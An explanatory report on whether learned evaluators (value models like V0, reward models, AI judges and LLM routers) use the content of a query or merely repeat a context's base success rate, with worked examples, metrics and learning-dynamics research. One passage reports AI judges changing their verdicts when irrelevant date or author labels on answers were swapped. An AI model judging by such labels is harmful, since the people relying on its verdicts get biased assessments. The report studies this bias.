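# How to tell whether a learned evaluator judges the query or repeats a base rate

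## What is the difference between judging a query and repeating a base rate?

A learned evaluator is a model trained to predict or score an outcome, such as whether an AI system will solve a problem or which of two answers people will prefer. Developers use one when checking the outcome directly would cost too much or come too late. They use its predictions to train language models and to decide which system should handle a request.

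An evaluator usually receives more than the item it has to judge, such as the past record of the system attempting the item or some other sign of which system it is. This information alone can predict the outcome fairly well, since a system that has solved 80% of its problems so far will probably solve the next one, whatever it is. An evaluator can therefore be right most of the time without using the item at all, and common measures of quality may not reveal this. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026) frame the problem this way in *V0*, where they build their own evaluator.

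X is the query, the item whose content the evaluator should use. C is the context, everything else the evaluator receives or can infer. Y is the outcome, which in this report is usually 1 for success or 0 for failure.

### What X, C and Y are in practice

V0 is a value model, which predicts how well a language model will do on a prompt. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and adjusts towards the attempts that earned a reward. This requires predictions like V0's, because an attempt counts as good only if it did better than expected. The model being trained is called the policy. For V0, X is a problem, C is the policy's record of successes and failures on other problems (256 in the main experiments), and Y is whether the policy will solve X. V0 predicts Y before the policy starts its answer. To get reliable values of Y, Zhang and colleagues had the policy try each problem ten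 times and used a success rate of one half as the dividing line.

A reward model scores an answer that already exists. Developers often train it on comparisons in which people picked the better of two answers, so X is the question with its two answers, and Y is 1 if people preferred the first. The context, C, is harder to identify. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) train evaluators that receive the name of the model that wrote an answer, and they note that reward models don't receive it. But an answer's layout and phrasing can reveal its author, and a question can reveal which dataset it came from. If one author's answers win most of their comparisons, the features that reveal the author also predict Y. Whether an answer's length belongs to X or to C is therefore partly a choice, which testers have to make before they test a reward model.

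An AI judge is a general-purpose language model instructed to compare answers. In *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026), the judge receives a task and two candidate answers, picks the better one and gives a short reason. X is the task with the two answers, and Y is which answer is actually better. C includes the order of the answers and any label that shows who wrote them or when.

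### Two systems and two types of problem

An invented example shows the difference precisely. A weak system (W) and a strong system (S) each face algebra problems (A) and geometry problems (G). Both systems appear equally often, and so do both types of problem. W solves 40% of algebra problems and no geometry problems. S solves 70% of algebra problems and 90% of geometry problems. The context C is the system, and the query X is the problem. Only the problem's type matters in this example.

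A conditional probability is the share of cases with some outcome among the cases that meet a condition. For example, P(Y = 1 | C = W) is the share of W's attempts that succeed, which is (0.4 + 0) / 2 = 0.2. This share is W's base rate, written μ(W). The base rate of S is μ(S) = (0.7 + 0.9) / 2 = 0.8. A condition can also have two parts. P(Y = 1 | X = A, C = W) covers only W's attempts at algebra and equals 0.4. Averaging over systems gives a success rate of 0.55 for algebra and 0.45 for geometry.

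Four predictors use these numbers differently. The base-rate predictor outputs μ(C) whatever the query is. The query-only predictor outputs the average for the problem type and ignores the system. The additive predictor adds the system's average to the problem type's average and subtracts the overall success rate, 0.5, which would otherwise count twice. The full conditional, P(Y | X, C), is the best possible prediction from both the query and the context.

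| System and problem | Base-rate, P(Y = 1 \| C) | Query-only | Additive | Full conditional, P(Y = 1 \| X, C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W, algebra | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.4 |
| W, geometry | 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0 |
| S, algebra | 0.8 | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.7 |
| S, geometry | 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.9 |

The additive predictor uses the problem, but because algebra is easier on average, it rates algebra above geometry for both systems, even though S is better at geometry. It omits the interaction, the part of the outcome that depends on the particular combination of system and problem. Here the interaction has a magnitude of 0.15 in every row. It is positive for W on algebra and S on geometry, and negative in the other two rows.

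Repeating the base rate would be good enough if the outcome were conditionally independent of the query given the context, meaning that for anyone who already knows the context, learning the query gives no further information about the outcome. Each system would then do equally well on algebra and geometry, and nothing could beat the base-rate predictor. In the example, this condition fails because the type of problem makes a difference of 0.4 for W and 0.2 for S. The base-rate predictor's output is still independent of the query given the context, by construction.

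The query-only predictor makes the opposite assumption, that the system doesn't matter once the problem is given. Zhang and colleagues find this assumption in one of their baselines, a large reward model for mathematics that scored each problem without information about the policy. They note that the assumption holds only if all policies are equally capable.

### How well the base-rate predictor scores

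An evaluator is calibrated if its probabilities match frequencies. Xiao and colleagues write that a confidence of 90% "should correspond to a 90% chance of the answer being correct". The base-rate predictor is perfectly calibrated, since exactly 20% of the cases to which it gives 0.2 are successes, as are exactly 80% of those to which it gives 0.8. But calibration is a property of groups of cases with the same output, and the cases in a group can have very different chances of success. For example, the predictor gives 0.2 both to W's algebra, where the chance is 0.4, and to W's geometry, where it is 0.

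Accuracy doesn't distinguish the base-rate predictor from the full conditional either. If we turn each output into a yes or no at 0.5, the base-rate predictor, which never reads the query, forecasts failure for W and success for S. It is right 80% of the time. The full conditional is the best possible evaluator, but it is also right 80% of the time. It makes the same yes-or-no forecasts because all of W's chances of success lie below one half and all of S's lie above it.

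The AUC, or area under the curve that plots hits against false alarms, measures ranking. It is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting one half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Xiao and colleagues report AUC alongside accuracy, and their results for one target model, Gemma3-27B, show why this is useful. The model correctly answers 78.8% of the questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam set, so a predictor that always outputs "correct" reaches about that accuracy with no skill. The evaluator they trained on that model alone had an accuracy of 79.6%, only 0.8 percentage points higher, but its AUC was 0.811, compared with 0.5 for a constant output.

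That protection weakens once the test data include several systems, because the base-rate predictor's output then varies between them. In the example, S produces 80% of all successes and W produces 80% of all failures. A randomly chosen success and failure therefore come from S and W respectively with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and the base-rate predictor orders those pairs correctly. In another 0.32 of the pairs, both cases come from the same system, so they tie and earn half credit. The pooled AUC is 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80. The additive predictor reaches 0.825 and the full conditional 0.875, so using the query perfectly adds only 0.075 over ignoring it. Someone who saw only the 0.80 would have little reason to suspect that the predictor ignores the query.

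Comparison with a baseline can distinguish judging the query from repeating a base rate only if the baseline uses each system's own success rate. *Can LLMs Predict Their Own Failures?* (2025) uses the Brier skill score, which measures how far an evaluator reduces the average squared error relative to a predictor that outputs only the share of successes. If that share is the overall 0.5, the baseline's error is 0.25. A predictor that repeats each system's success rate, with an error of 0.16, then gets a skill score of 0.36 without judging the query. If the baseline also uses each system's own rate, the two predictors are identical and the skill score is zero.

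The invented 80% is close to a figure from a real dataset. In *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing*, Garg and Sagtani (2026) trained routers, which are programs that choose a model for each query, on four sizes of Google's Gemma 4. The label was the cheapest size whose answer an AI judge accepted as correct and complete, and for 79.3% of the training queries that was the smallest model. The standard routers chose the smallest model for every query. Routers trained on random features or shuffled labels did the same, so the standard routers were not using what the queries contained. With only one context, always choosing the smallest model is the same as outputting the most common label.

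### Base rates are legitimate evidence

An evaluator should still use the context. In the example, the query-only predictor, which ignores context, has a squared error of 0.2475, barely better than outputting 0.5 every time, while the full conditional has an error of 0.135. Most of the achievable improvement comes from the base rate. Zhang and colleagues call the average success rates of policies and of queries "valid components of the ground truth" and reject the idea that a good evaluator should disregard them.

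In one reported case, an evaluator needs information about which model is solving the problem. Two language models, with about 1.5 and 4 billion parameters, received the same problem about the smallest distance from a point to a set of complex numbers. Their opening steps were nearly identical and correctly led to a straight line and a circle of radius 2. The larger model then found that the point lies inside the circle and subtracted. The smaller one did not determine where the point lay, switched to trigonometry and made an error. An evaluator given only the problem and those opening steps would have had to give both models the same chance of success.

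A base-rate predictor fails because it doesn't use the query. Removing the base rate to correct this creates another fault. Lai, Chen and Ye (2026) found in *When LLM Routers Overpay* that removing each model's average score made routers less likely to choose expensive models but often led to worse answers.

A base rate is evidence only where the context bears on the outcome, and for AI judges it may not. Marioriyad and colleagues attached made-up labels to answers, then swapped the labels without changing the texts. On pairs of creative texts, swapping the dates 1950 and 2025 changed how often the judge picked the first answer by between 9 percentage points (Gemini-2.0-Flash) and 71 (Claude-3-Haiku), though these models are now old. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) reports shifts towards the answer that the label favours even when both texts are independent outputs of one model. The labels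 in these experiments carry no information about quality, so the true base rate is the same under each label, and a judge with correct base rates would not change its choices. Judges that shifted may still have used the texts, while also giving weight to the label.

### What the difference costs in use

One use for a value model is deciding how many attempts each problem deserves. V0 served this purpose in a training method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which the policy tries each problem several times and learns from the contrast between its better and worse attempts. If all the attempts succeed, or all fail, there is no contrast and the computation is wasted. Zhang and colleagues therefore value B attempts at a problem with success probability p at

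B(1 − p)[1 − (1 − p)^(B−1)],

which is the expected number of failed attempts, counting only groups that contain at least one success. Put W from the example through this with eight attempts per problem. An algebra problem is worth 4.67 and a geometry problem 0, since W never solves one. The base-rate predictor supplies p = 0.2 in both cases and gets 5.06 for each. Half of W's attempts would go to problems from which it can learn nothing, and no amount of calibration would reveal which half.

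In the actual experiment, allocating attempts using V0's predictions raised accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics contest, to 50.2%. Accuracy was 44.6% when the predictions came from success rates in the previous pass through the data, and 41.0% when every query got the same number of attempts. AIME has only 30 problems, so these scores are noisy. On three other test sets, V0 beat the older success rates by between half a point and about three points, and on a fourth it was half a point behind.

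Routing is the other common use. A router that picks the system with the highest predicted success will pick S every time if the predictions are base rates. On accuracy alone, that is correct here, since S beats W at both types of problem. But suppose S is expensive and the budget lets it handle only half the problems. Using S instead of W raises the success rate by 0.9 on geometry and 0.3 on algebra, so a router using the full conditional sends geometry to S and algebra to W, for an average success rate of 0.65. The base-rate predictor gives a gain of 0.6 on every problem, so the router can only pick an arbitrary half to send to S, which yields 0.5. The additive predictor also gives a gain of 0.6 for both types, because it omits the interaction between system and problem type that the router needs to choose between them.

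Real routers show the same tendency. *LLMRank* (2025) reports that many methods send most queries to the single best model at a given cost. To find the source of the preference, Lai and colleagues split each router's score into an average for the model and a remainder specific to the query. When an expensive and a cheaper model did equally well, their regression router preferred the expensive one 97.6% of the time. Using only the averages, it did so 98.6% of the time. For the three types of router that shared this pattern, using only the remainders gave between 46% and 49.4%, which is close to chance. In *The Routing Plateau*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 21 routing methods on five benchmarks and concluded that they mainly learn which models are good overall. The five best methods differed by 0.22 percentage points on average, while even the best configurations were 10.6 to 29.4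 points behind an oracle that chooses after seeing every model's result. No real router can match such an oracle, so the gap overstates how much routers could improve.

The query does contain some of the missing information. *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) used a model's internal activations, taken after it had read a question and before it had produced any output, to predict whether it would answer correctly. Predictors trained on trivia also worked on other knowledge datasets. It is less clear whether a router can benefit from such information. *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided* (Wang, White and colleagues, 2026) examined six commercial routers and found at most a weak relation between the difficulty of a query and the strength of the chosen model. Most routers sent nearly all the queries from one data source to one model, as if the choice depended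 on the source and hardly at all on the query. But difficulty is an imperfect test, because strong and weak models both fail on the hardest queries, so paying for the strong one helps little. Wang and colleagues also built a router that did respond to difficulty, and it was no more accurate than choosing at random between two well-chosen models at the same cost.

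## Why would training produce an evaluator that repeats the base rate?

Zhang and colleagues explain the problem in V0 with two claims: an evaluator can lower its training loss by learning base rates alone, and base rates are easier to learn than anything about the query. They prove the first claim but only assert the second. Even if both claims are true, they don't explain why training would stop once the evaluator has learned the base rates, because it can lower its loss further by using the query.

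### How V0 makes a prediction

V0 uses an embedding model, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, to convert the text of the new problem, and of each of the 256 problems in the policy's record, into 1,024 numbers that represent its meaning. An adapter then turns each list of numbers into 1,008 features. It has 168 learned probes that extract six numbers each, and it adjusts the probes slightly for each problem. Like a column in a table, each feature is meant to measure the same thing for every problem, such as how much arithmetic the problem needs.

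The last component, TabPFN, is a network pretrained to fill in missing labels in tables, and it needs that format. It receives 256 rows with known results and one row for the new problem, and it outputs a probability of success in a single pass. When the policy changes, V0 needs a new record but no new training. *V0.5* (2026) describes a successor that keeps this design. Zhang and colleagues trained only the adapter and left the embedding model and TabPFN unchanged.

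This structure probably produces something close to a base-rate predictor even before the adapter is trained. If the features contain no information about success, the best prediction from the table is the share of successes among its 256 rows, and TabPFN's pretraining prepared it to make such predictions. The table also has enough rows to estimate the base rate well. For a policy that solves 20% of problems, the standard error is 2.5 percentage points with 256 rows and 7 points with 32. Working out which kinds of problem the policy solves takes more data, because each kind appears in only some of the rows. With 32 rows, V0's ability to rank problems for a single policy fell almost to chance.

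To get policies of many strengths, Zhang and colleagues trained three language models, with about 1.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, on a set of mathematics problems called DAPO-Math-17k. They saved a copy of each model, called a checkpoint, after every 1,024 training samples, for about 247 checkpoints per model. Each checkpoint counts as a separate policy, with its own record and its own ten attempts at each problem. For each checkpoint, they drew the 256 rows from one pool of results and 200 to 800 training examples from another.

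V0 was tested in two ways. In the main version, a test problem may have appeared in training with an earlier checkpoint. In the stricter version, test problems never appear in training with any checkpoint.

### Dividing the information between context and query

Zhang and colleagues measure what the context and the query contribute in bits. The entropy H(Y) is the uncertainty about the outcome before anything else is known. For an outcome with probability p it is

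h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

which is 1 bit at p = 0.5 and 0 when the outcome is certain. H(Y | C) is the average uncertainty that remains once the context is known, and H(Y | X, C) is what remains when the query is known too. The mutual information I(Y; X, C) is the total reduction. Adding and subtracting H(Y | C) splits it into two parts:

I(Y; X, C) = H(Y) − H(Y | X, C)

= [H(Y) − H(Y | C)] + [H(Y | C) − H(Y | X, C)]

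= I(Y; C) + I(Y; X | C).

Zhang and colleagues call the first part the context shortcut and the second causal reasoning.

In the example with weak system W and strong system S, half of all attempts succeed, so H(Y) = 1. The base rates are 0.2 for W and 0.8 for S, and h is 0.722 at both, so H(Y | C) = 0.722. The four combinations of system and problem type have success rates of 0.4, 0, 0.7 and 0.9, and the average of h over them is 0.580. The context contributes 1 − 0.722 = 0.278 bits, and the query adds 0.722 − 0.580 = 0.142 bits.

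The split changes if the query is counted first. Algebra has a success rate of 0.55 and geometry 0.45, so the type of problem alone contributes only I(Y; X) = 0.007 bits. The context then adds I(Y; C | X) = 0.412 bits. The total is the same apart from rounding, but the context's share rises from 66% to 98%. The difference, about 0.134 bits, is information that neither variable gives alone, and it is credited to whichever variable is counted second. The 0.142 bits therefore correctly measure what the query adds for someone who already knows the system, but not how much of the outcome is "due to" the query. They describe the data and don't depend on which evaluator is trained on it.

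Zhang and colleagues call the context term dominant. That is true of their invented example but needn't be true of real data. Their routing experiment reports the accuracy of eleven language models on twelve test sets. If every model and test set has equal weight, knowing which model is answering gives only about 0.03 bits of information about whether the answer is correct, because most of the models have average accuracies between 35% and 52%. Knowing which test set the problem comes from gives about 0.20 bits, because the models solve 96% of the problems in the easiest set and about 10% of those in the two hardest. Even a crude reading of the query would be more informative here than the base rate. V0's training checkpoints are a different collection, and their base rates may be further apart.

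### What V0's theorem proves

The training loss is cross-entropy, which for each example is −log₂ of the probability that the evaluator gave to the outcome that occurred, so a confident mistake produces a large loss. V0 states in Theorem 4.1 that if the base rate μ(C) differs between contexts, then the mutual information I(Y; C) is above zero and a predictor that uses only the context can achieve a loss below the entropy H(Y).

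Within one context, a predictor that ignores the query outputs a constant. The best constant is the base rate, μ(C), which gives an average loss of h(μ(C)). Averaged over all contexts, this loss is H(Y | C). The curve of h bends downwards everywhere, so the average of its values at several different points is lower than its value at the average of those points. The average of μ(C) is the overall success rate, where the value of h is H(Y), so H(Y | C) < H(Y). The published proof is for an overall success rate of one half, but the argument works for any rate. In the example, the average of h(0.2) and h(0.8) is 0.722, while h(0.5) is 1.

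So an evaluator gains by learning base rates. The theorem does not show that it gains by stopping there. For any predictor q(X, C), the expected cross-entropy is

H(Y | X, C) + the average divergence of q from P(Y | X, C),

where the divergence is never negative and is zero only if the two distributions are the same. The full conditional therefore has the lowest possible loss. The base-rate predictor's loss is higher by exactly I(Y; X | C), which is 0.142 bits in the example. Cross-entropy rewards both the base rate and the query, and the evaluator that minimises it uses both.

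The individual training steps show the same thing. Suppose an evaluator has learned to output 0.2 for everything W attempts. On algebra, where W succeeds 40% of the time, cross-entropy pushes the output up with an average force of 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2. On geometry, where W always fails, it pushes the output down with a force of 0.2. The two forces cancel only if the evaluator can't tell algebra from geometry. Otherwise, training moves the two outputs apart.

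### What could keep training at the base rate

The evaluator may fail to separate the two kinds of problem because its input doesn't distinguish them. V0's embedding model stays fixed, so the adapter cannot recover anything the embedding leaves out. If the embedding's 1,024 numbers represented a problem's topic but not its difficulty, the best possible predictor from those numbers could be close to the base rate, even though the problem's text contained more information. The same thing happens when the input contains the distinction but the trainable part is too simple to extract it.

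Lu and colleagues tested some of these explanations on routers. They built a training set of 302,371 queries, more than ten times the size of their earlier one, and labelled it for nine models. They also tried larger encoders and adjusted the encoders during training. Together these changes raised the accuracy of eight routers by 1.24 percentage points on average and by 2.13 at most, but the routers remained far below the oracle. Noisy labels were not the main reason either, because about 93% of the gap between the best router and the oracle remained when they replaced single attempts with the majority result of ten.

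They suggest that routers may need more than the query, such as the beginning of each model's answer. If that is right, a router that mostly learns average model strength has learned nearly all it can from the query. But the experiment can't show whether the text lacks the information or the encoders fail to extract it. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues succeeded using a model's own internal activations, which suggests that extraction is at least part of the problem. Wang and colleagues think that prediction from the query alone may become harder as cheap models improve.

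Too little data can also lead an evaluator to repeat the base rate, even when there is a signal to learn. All 200 to 800 training examples for a checkpoint help to establish its base rate, but only a few concern any particular kind of problem. As the evaluator fits the differences between kinds of problem, it will also fit accidental ones, and its loss on new problems may rise. If the developer stops training when that loss stops falling, the evaluator could end up near the base rate. In V0's comparison of adapters, validation performance peaked at step 39 for the version Zhang and colleagues chose, and at step 4 for a standard feed-forward network.

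A router that has learned something about the query may still favour the strongest model, as if it had learned only averages. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026), a survey, reports an explanation by Lai and Ye. Training teaches many routers to predict a score for each model, but the router's choice depends on which of several nearly equal scores is highest. Small prediction errors can reverse that order, and as a larger budget makes more models affordable, these errors increasingly lead the router to choose the strongest model.

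### Whether networks learn simple statistics first

The order of learning matters if training stops early. Zhang and colleagues describe the context term as an easy correlation and infer that gradient descent, the method that adjusts a network's weights, will reduce the error from that term first. They don't prove this or test it experimentally, but research on other kinds of network makes it plausible.

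At the start of training, networks often ignore their input. In *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* (2024), Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues trained networks to assign labels arranged in a hierarchy. Early on, the networks gave nearly the same output for every input, close to the average of all the labels. Rubruck and colleagues prove that this happens in linear networks with bias terms, which are adjustable constants added within a layer. These networks learn the strongest pattern in the data fastest, and under the conditions of the proof that pattern is the average. The conditions include a symmetry that a single success-or-failure output lacks, so the proof doesn't directly cover most evaluators.

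In experiments beyond the proof, image networks without bias terms also moved towards the average label when they learned from ordinary pictures of handwritten digits. This stopped when Rubruck and colleagues placed each class of digit in a separate part of a larger image, which removed the similarities between classes. People who learned a version of the task over three days showed a comparable early bias. In the running example, though, the average label is 0.5 for both systems. An evaluator that outputs 0.5 for both ignores the context as well as the query, so these results apply to the stage before an evaluator has learned any base rates.

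Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) studied the next stage in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*. They altered images of one class so that the average value of each pixel, and the correlations between pixels, matched those of another class. After about 1,000 training steps, one type of network assigned more than 40% of the altered images to the class whose statistics they matched, compared with the 10% expected by chance. Later in training, the networks became less sensitive to these statistics. Similarly, language models became good at predicting text generated from the frequencies of single tokens (words or parts of words) before they became good at predicting text generated from the frequencies of pairs. *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models* (2026) cites theory and experiments that support this order of learning in image classification and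 next-token prediction.

The closest parallel to V0 is in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2024). They trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on sequences in which each symbol depends on the one before it. The rule changes from sequence to sequence, so the network has to infer it from the context. At first the network gave every symbol the same probability. It then predicted each symbol according to how often it had occurred in the sequence so far, which amounts to a base rate for that sequence. It began to use the preceding symbol correctly only after that, in a rapid transition. Edelman and colleagues also found evidence that the simpler solution may delay the correct one.

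Someone watching the loss could mistake a plateau for the end of training. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025) reports that transformers have often learned part of a task while their overall loss is barely moving. In one task, the first symbol of the answer was a copy of the first symbol of the input, and the network quickly got it right while still doing badly on the rest. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) finds that, in a simplified mathematical model, the loss is flat near the starting point, then drops steeply, then flattens again. Training that stopped in the first flat region would miss the better solution beyond it.

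In the experiments of Rubruck, Belrose and Edelman, the networks moved on from the simple solution. The evidence therefore supports a temporary preference for simple statistics, which becomes permanent only if something else stops the training. The reason for the preference is also uncertain. *Position* (2026), which argues that researchers should study how models develop during training, raises the possibility that networks learn frequent patterns first, and that simple patterns happen to be frequent in the data people collect. Whether networks favor simple patterns or frequent ones, an evaluator should learn base rates early, since the base rate is simple and every example from a context gives information about it. If frequency is the reason, however, a developer could help the evaluator learn a particular kind of query sooner by including more examples of it.

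The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that the strongest evidence about such effects would come from deliberately changing the training data, which researchers seldom do at realistic scale because of the cost. Evaluators like V0's adapter are small enough for this. A researcher could train several on data that differ only in how far apart the base rates are, then compare how soon each begins to use the query.

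### Reading a loss curve

The entropies calculated above also provide fixed points against which to read an evaluator's loss. For the running example, the losses are as follows.

| Predictor | Average cross-entropy, in bits |
|---|---|
| Constant 0.5 | 1 |
| Query-only | 0.993 |
| Base-rate | 0.722 |
| Additive | 0.711 |
| Full conditional | 0.580 |

A predictor that ignores the query can do no better than the base rate within each context, so its expected loss cannot be below H(Y | C), which is 0.722 here. An evaluator with a loss of 0.65 on held-out queries must therefore be using the query. Belrose and colleagues similarly compared language models' loss with the entropy of single-token frequencies (2.89 bits per byte of text) and token-pair frequencies (2.04).

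Passing this test shows that the evaluator uses the query, though not how well. The additive predictor passes with 0.711, even though it wrongly rates algebra above geometry for S.

A loss above the floor doesn't show whether an evaluator uses the query. Consider an evaluator that starts at 0.5, adds the system's success rate on that type of problem, and subtracts the system's overall base rate. It outputs 0.7 and 0.3 for W's algebra and geometry, and 0.4 and 0.6 for S's. It ranks the two types correctly for both systems, but its loss is 0.926 because it leaves out the base rates. An overconfident evaluator can also use the query and have a loss above the floor. A loss curve that flattens at exactly 0.722 is a reason to suspect that the evaluator repeats the base rate, but it isn't proof, since an evaluator that uses the query but is poorly calibrated could have the same loss.

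If C leaves out something the evaluator receives, such as the source of each problem, the calculated floor will be too high, and an evaluator could get below it with that information alone. The floor and the loss must also use the same labels. Suppose a policy solves a problem in six attempts out of ten. With a cut-off at one half, the label is 1, and a perfect predictor of the label has no loss. If the label is the success rate, 0.6, the lowest possible loss on that problem is h(0.6) = 0.971. The floor applies to expected loss, so an evaluator that gets slightly below it on a few hundred problems may have done so by chance.

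The test doesn't work on training data, because an evaluator with enough capacity can memorise each training problem's label and bring the loss close to zero without learning anything about new problems. In V0's data, the same problem can appear with many checkpoints, and neighbouring checkpoints will usually have similar results on it. Memorising a problem's past results would then lower the loss even on new pairings of that problem with a checkpoint, so the test needs queries that never appear in training with any context.

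### What label balancing does to the shortcut

Developers often balance their training data so that successes and failures are equally common. With only one context, this removes the advantage of always predicting the more common label. Garg and Sagtani, whose routers always chose the smallest model, recommend better labels and training objectives that weigh mistakes by their consequences. They estimate that the two changes together would gain 13 to 17 percentage points on knowledge tests. They argue that the grading caused part of the imbalance in their labels. On MMLU, the AI judge accepted only 58.3% of the largest model's answers as correct and complete, although 82.1% of them had the right letter.

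With several contexts, the effect depends on whether the labels are balanced overall or within each context. The running example is already balanced overall, with a success rate of one half, and the context still contributes 0.278 bits. Balancing within each context makes every base rate in the training labels 0.5, so μ(C) no longer varies, I(Y; C) is zero and the condition of Theorem 4.1 doesn't hold. The original base-rate predictor, which outputs 0.2 for W and 0.8 for S, would then have a loss of 1.322 bits, worse than always outputting 0.5, so training would push an evaluator away from the original base rates.

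This kind of balancing also changes what the evaluator learns about each problem. To balance W's examples, a developer would discard three quarters of its failures at random and keep all its successes, and would do the reverse for S. The success rates would become:

| System and problem | Original success rate | After balancing within each system |
|---|---|---|
| W, algebra | 0.4 | 0.73 |
| W, geometry | 0 | 0 |
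| S, algebra | 0.7 | 0.37 |
| S, geometry | 0.9 | 0.69 |

These rates still put the two types in the right order for each system, but an evaluator that learned them perfectly would predict that W is better than S at algebra. Anyone using it for routing would first have to correct its predictions for the original base rates.

Zhang and colleagues balanced V0's training labels, but their paper is unclear about how. In the theoretical section, they refer to a "global label balance" and assume that base rates still differ between policies. Their description of the data suggests that they balanced labels within each checkpoint. They report a ratio of one success to one failure and between 200 and 800 examples per checkpoint, depending on the policy's capability, as one would expect if the rarer outcome limited how many examples they could use. But in the caption to a chart of training and test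 examples, they write that the ratio of successes to failures shifts as the policy improves, which may apply only to the test examples.

If the balancing was within checkpoints, the theorem does not apply to V0's training labels, and the balancing had already removed the context shortcut from them before Zhang and colleagues added a ranking loss to counter it. Base rates could still have reached V0's predictions through the 256-row records, which kept each policy's natural proportion of successes and which TabPFN read without retraining. V0 compares checkpoints well on the same problem, which would be difficult if it had lost the base rates altogether, but either kind of balancing could produce that result.

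## Do rankings within a context and patterns of error settle the matter?

Zhang and colleagues tested whether V0 uses the query by scoring it on two kinds of ranking, rather than relying on the loss, and by checking whether its errors were correlated with the base rate or with problem difficulty. An evaluator that only repeats base rates fails one of the ranking measures completely. But the additive predictor, which uses only each system's average strength and each problem's average difficulty, can score above chance on both rankings and pass the error check, even though it doesn't model how system and problem combine.

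### Ranking queries for one system, and systems for one query

A tester finds the within-context AUC by computing the AUC separately for each context and averaging the results. In V0, a context is one checkpoint of the policy, so the measure shows whether V0 scores the problems that a checkpoint solves higher than those it fails. The base-rate predictor gives every problem in a context the same score, so every pair is tied and its within-context AUC is exactly 0.5.

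The same predictor had a pooled AUC of 0.80 in the example with weak system W and strong system S, because a pooled AUC also compares cases from different systems. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022), a paper on bias in medical prediction, gives the general formula for pooled AUC as a weighted average of the AUCs within and between groups. The within-context measure leaves out the comparisons between groups.

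Advertisers adopted this measure years before V0, under the name Group AUC. At the shopping site Taobao, engineers had found that a model with a better pooled AUC could do worse in production. *Optimized Cost per Click in Taobao Display Advertising* (2017) describes how they instead computed an AUC for each combination of user and advertising position, dropped the groups in which every case had the same outcome, and took a weighted average of the rest. *MAC* (2026) reports that Group AUC is the main criterion for a current production system and that it predicts live performance better than pooled AUC does.

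How a metric is calculated affects the result. *Quality Metrics in Recommender Systems* (2022) compared software libraries and found that some pool all users while others average over them, sometimes under the same metric name, and that reported values ranged from 0.283 to 0.858. Anyone testing an evaluator faces the same choices, because a system that fails every problem has no within-context AUC and has to be left out of the average.

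Pairwise accuracy keeps the query fixed and varies the system. Zhang and colleagues take one problem and two checkpoints that solved it at different rates, and they count V0 as right if it gives the higher probability to the checkpoint that did better. In the running example, S is better than W at both algebra and geometry. The base-rate predictor always gives S 0.8 and W 0.2, so its pairwise accuracy is perfect even though it does not use the problem. The query-only predictor gives both systems the same score, so it can do no better than chance.

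Zhang and colleagues recognise that a base-rate predictor would do well on pairwise accuracy but get 0.5 on within-context AUC, so they conclude that a good evaluator needs high scores on both. Their main results cover three policies, with about 1.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters.

| Evaluator | Within-context AUC (1.5B / 4B / 7B) | Pairwise accuracy (1.5B / 4B / 7B) |
|---|---|---|
| V0 | 0.913 / 0.904 / 0.879 | 0.940 / 0.884 / 0.956 |
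| Ordinary value model | 0.840 / 0.898 / 0.830 | 0.675 / 0.600 / 0.547 |
| Value model retrained at every step | 0.757 / 0.710 / 0.701 | 0.876 / 0.792 / 0.854 |
| Reward model | 0.539 / 0.629 / 0.693 | none reported |
| Success rate in the previous pass | 0.835 / 0.860 / 0.728 | 0.419 / 0.427 / 0.374 |

V0 is clearly not a base-rate predictor. It has the highest figure in every column, although its AUC for the 4-billion policy is only 0.006 above the ordinary value model's. The ordinary value model has the same architecture as the policy, receives only the problem, and continues training as the policy changes. Its weakness is the reverse of the base-rate predictor's, because it learns which problems the policy tends to solve but often can't tell whether a later checkpoint is better than an earlier one at the same problem.

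The baseline in the last row of the table doesn't read a problem's text. It looks up how often the policy solved the same problem on its previous pass through the data, and its within-context AUC is still as high as 0.860. (Its pairwise accuracy is below one half, probably because it often gives two checkpoints the same value and ties count as errors.) A high within-context AUC therefore shows that an evaluator distinguishes between queries, but it may do so by remembering them. In the version of the test that produced these figures, V0 could have seen a test problem during training with an earlier checkpoint.

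The comparison has no row for the base-rate predictor. Zhang and colleagues explain what it would score in principle but don't compute the score, which would require only the share of successes in each 256-row record. Without that score, we can't tell how much of V0's pairwise accuracy of 0.88 to 0.96 goes beyond knowing which checkpoint is stronger overall.

### What happens when the record is short

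Zhang and colleagues ran an experiment that gives some idea of the answer. They varied how many past results V0 receives about a policy.

| Results in the record | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within-context AUC | 0.538 | 0.553 | 0.589 | 0.705 | 0.733 |
| Pairwise accuracy | 0.765 | 0.776 | 0.804 | 0.839 | 0.856 |

With 32 results, V0 behaves almost like a base-rate predictor. It can hardly rank problems for a given checkpoint, yet it picks the better of two checkpoints about three times in four. Increasing the number of results to 512 adds 0.195 to the AUC but only 0.091 to the pairwise accuracy, so V0 gains most of its ability to compare checkpoints before it can predict much about individual problems.

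These scores are well below the 0.9 in the main results. They are close to V0's scores on problems that never appear in its training, so they probably come from that stricter version of the test.

AUC rises most, from 0.589 to 0.705, between 128 and 256 results. Zhang and colleagues think a shorter record contains too little data to describe what a policy can do. But they trained V0 with records of exactly 256 results, and if they didn't retrain it for each length, it may also have done badly on shorter records because they differed from its training records. That difference can't be the whole explanation, since V0 did best with 512 results.

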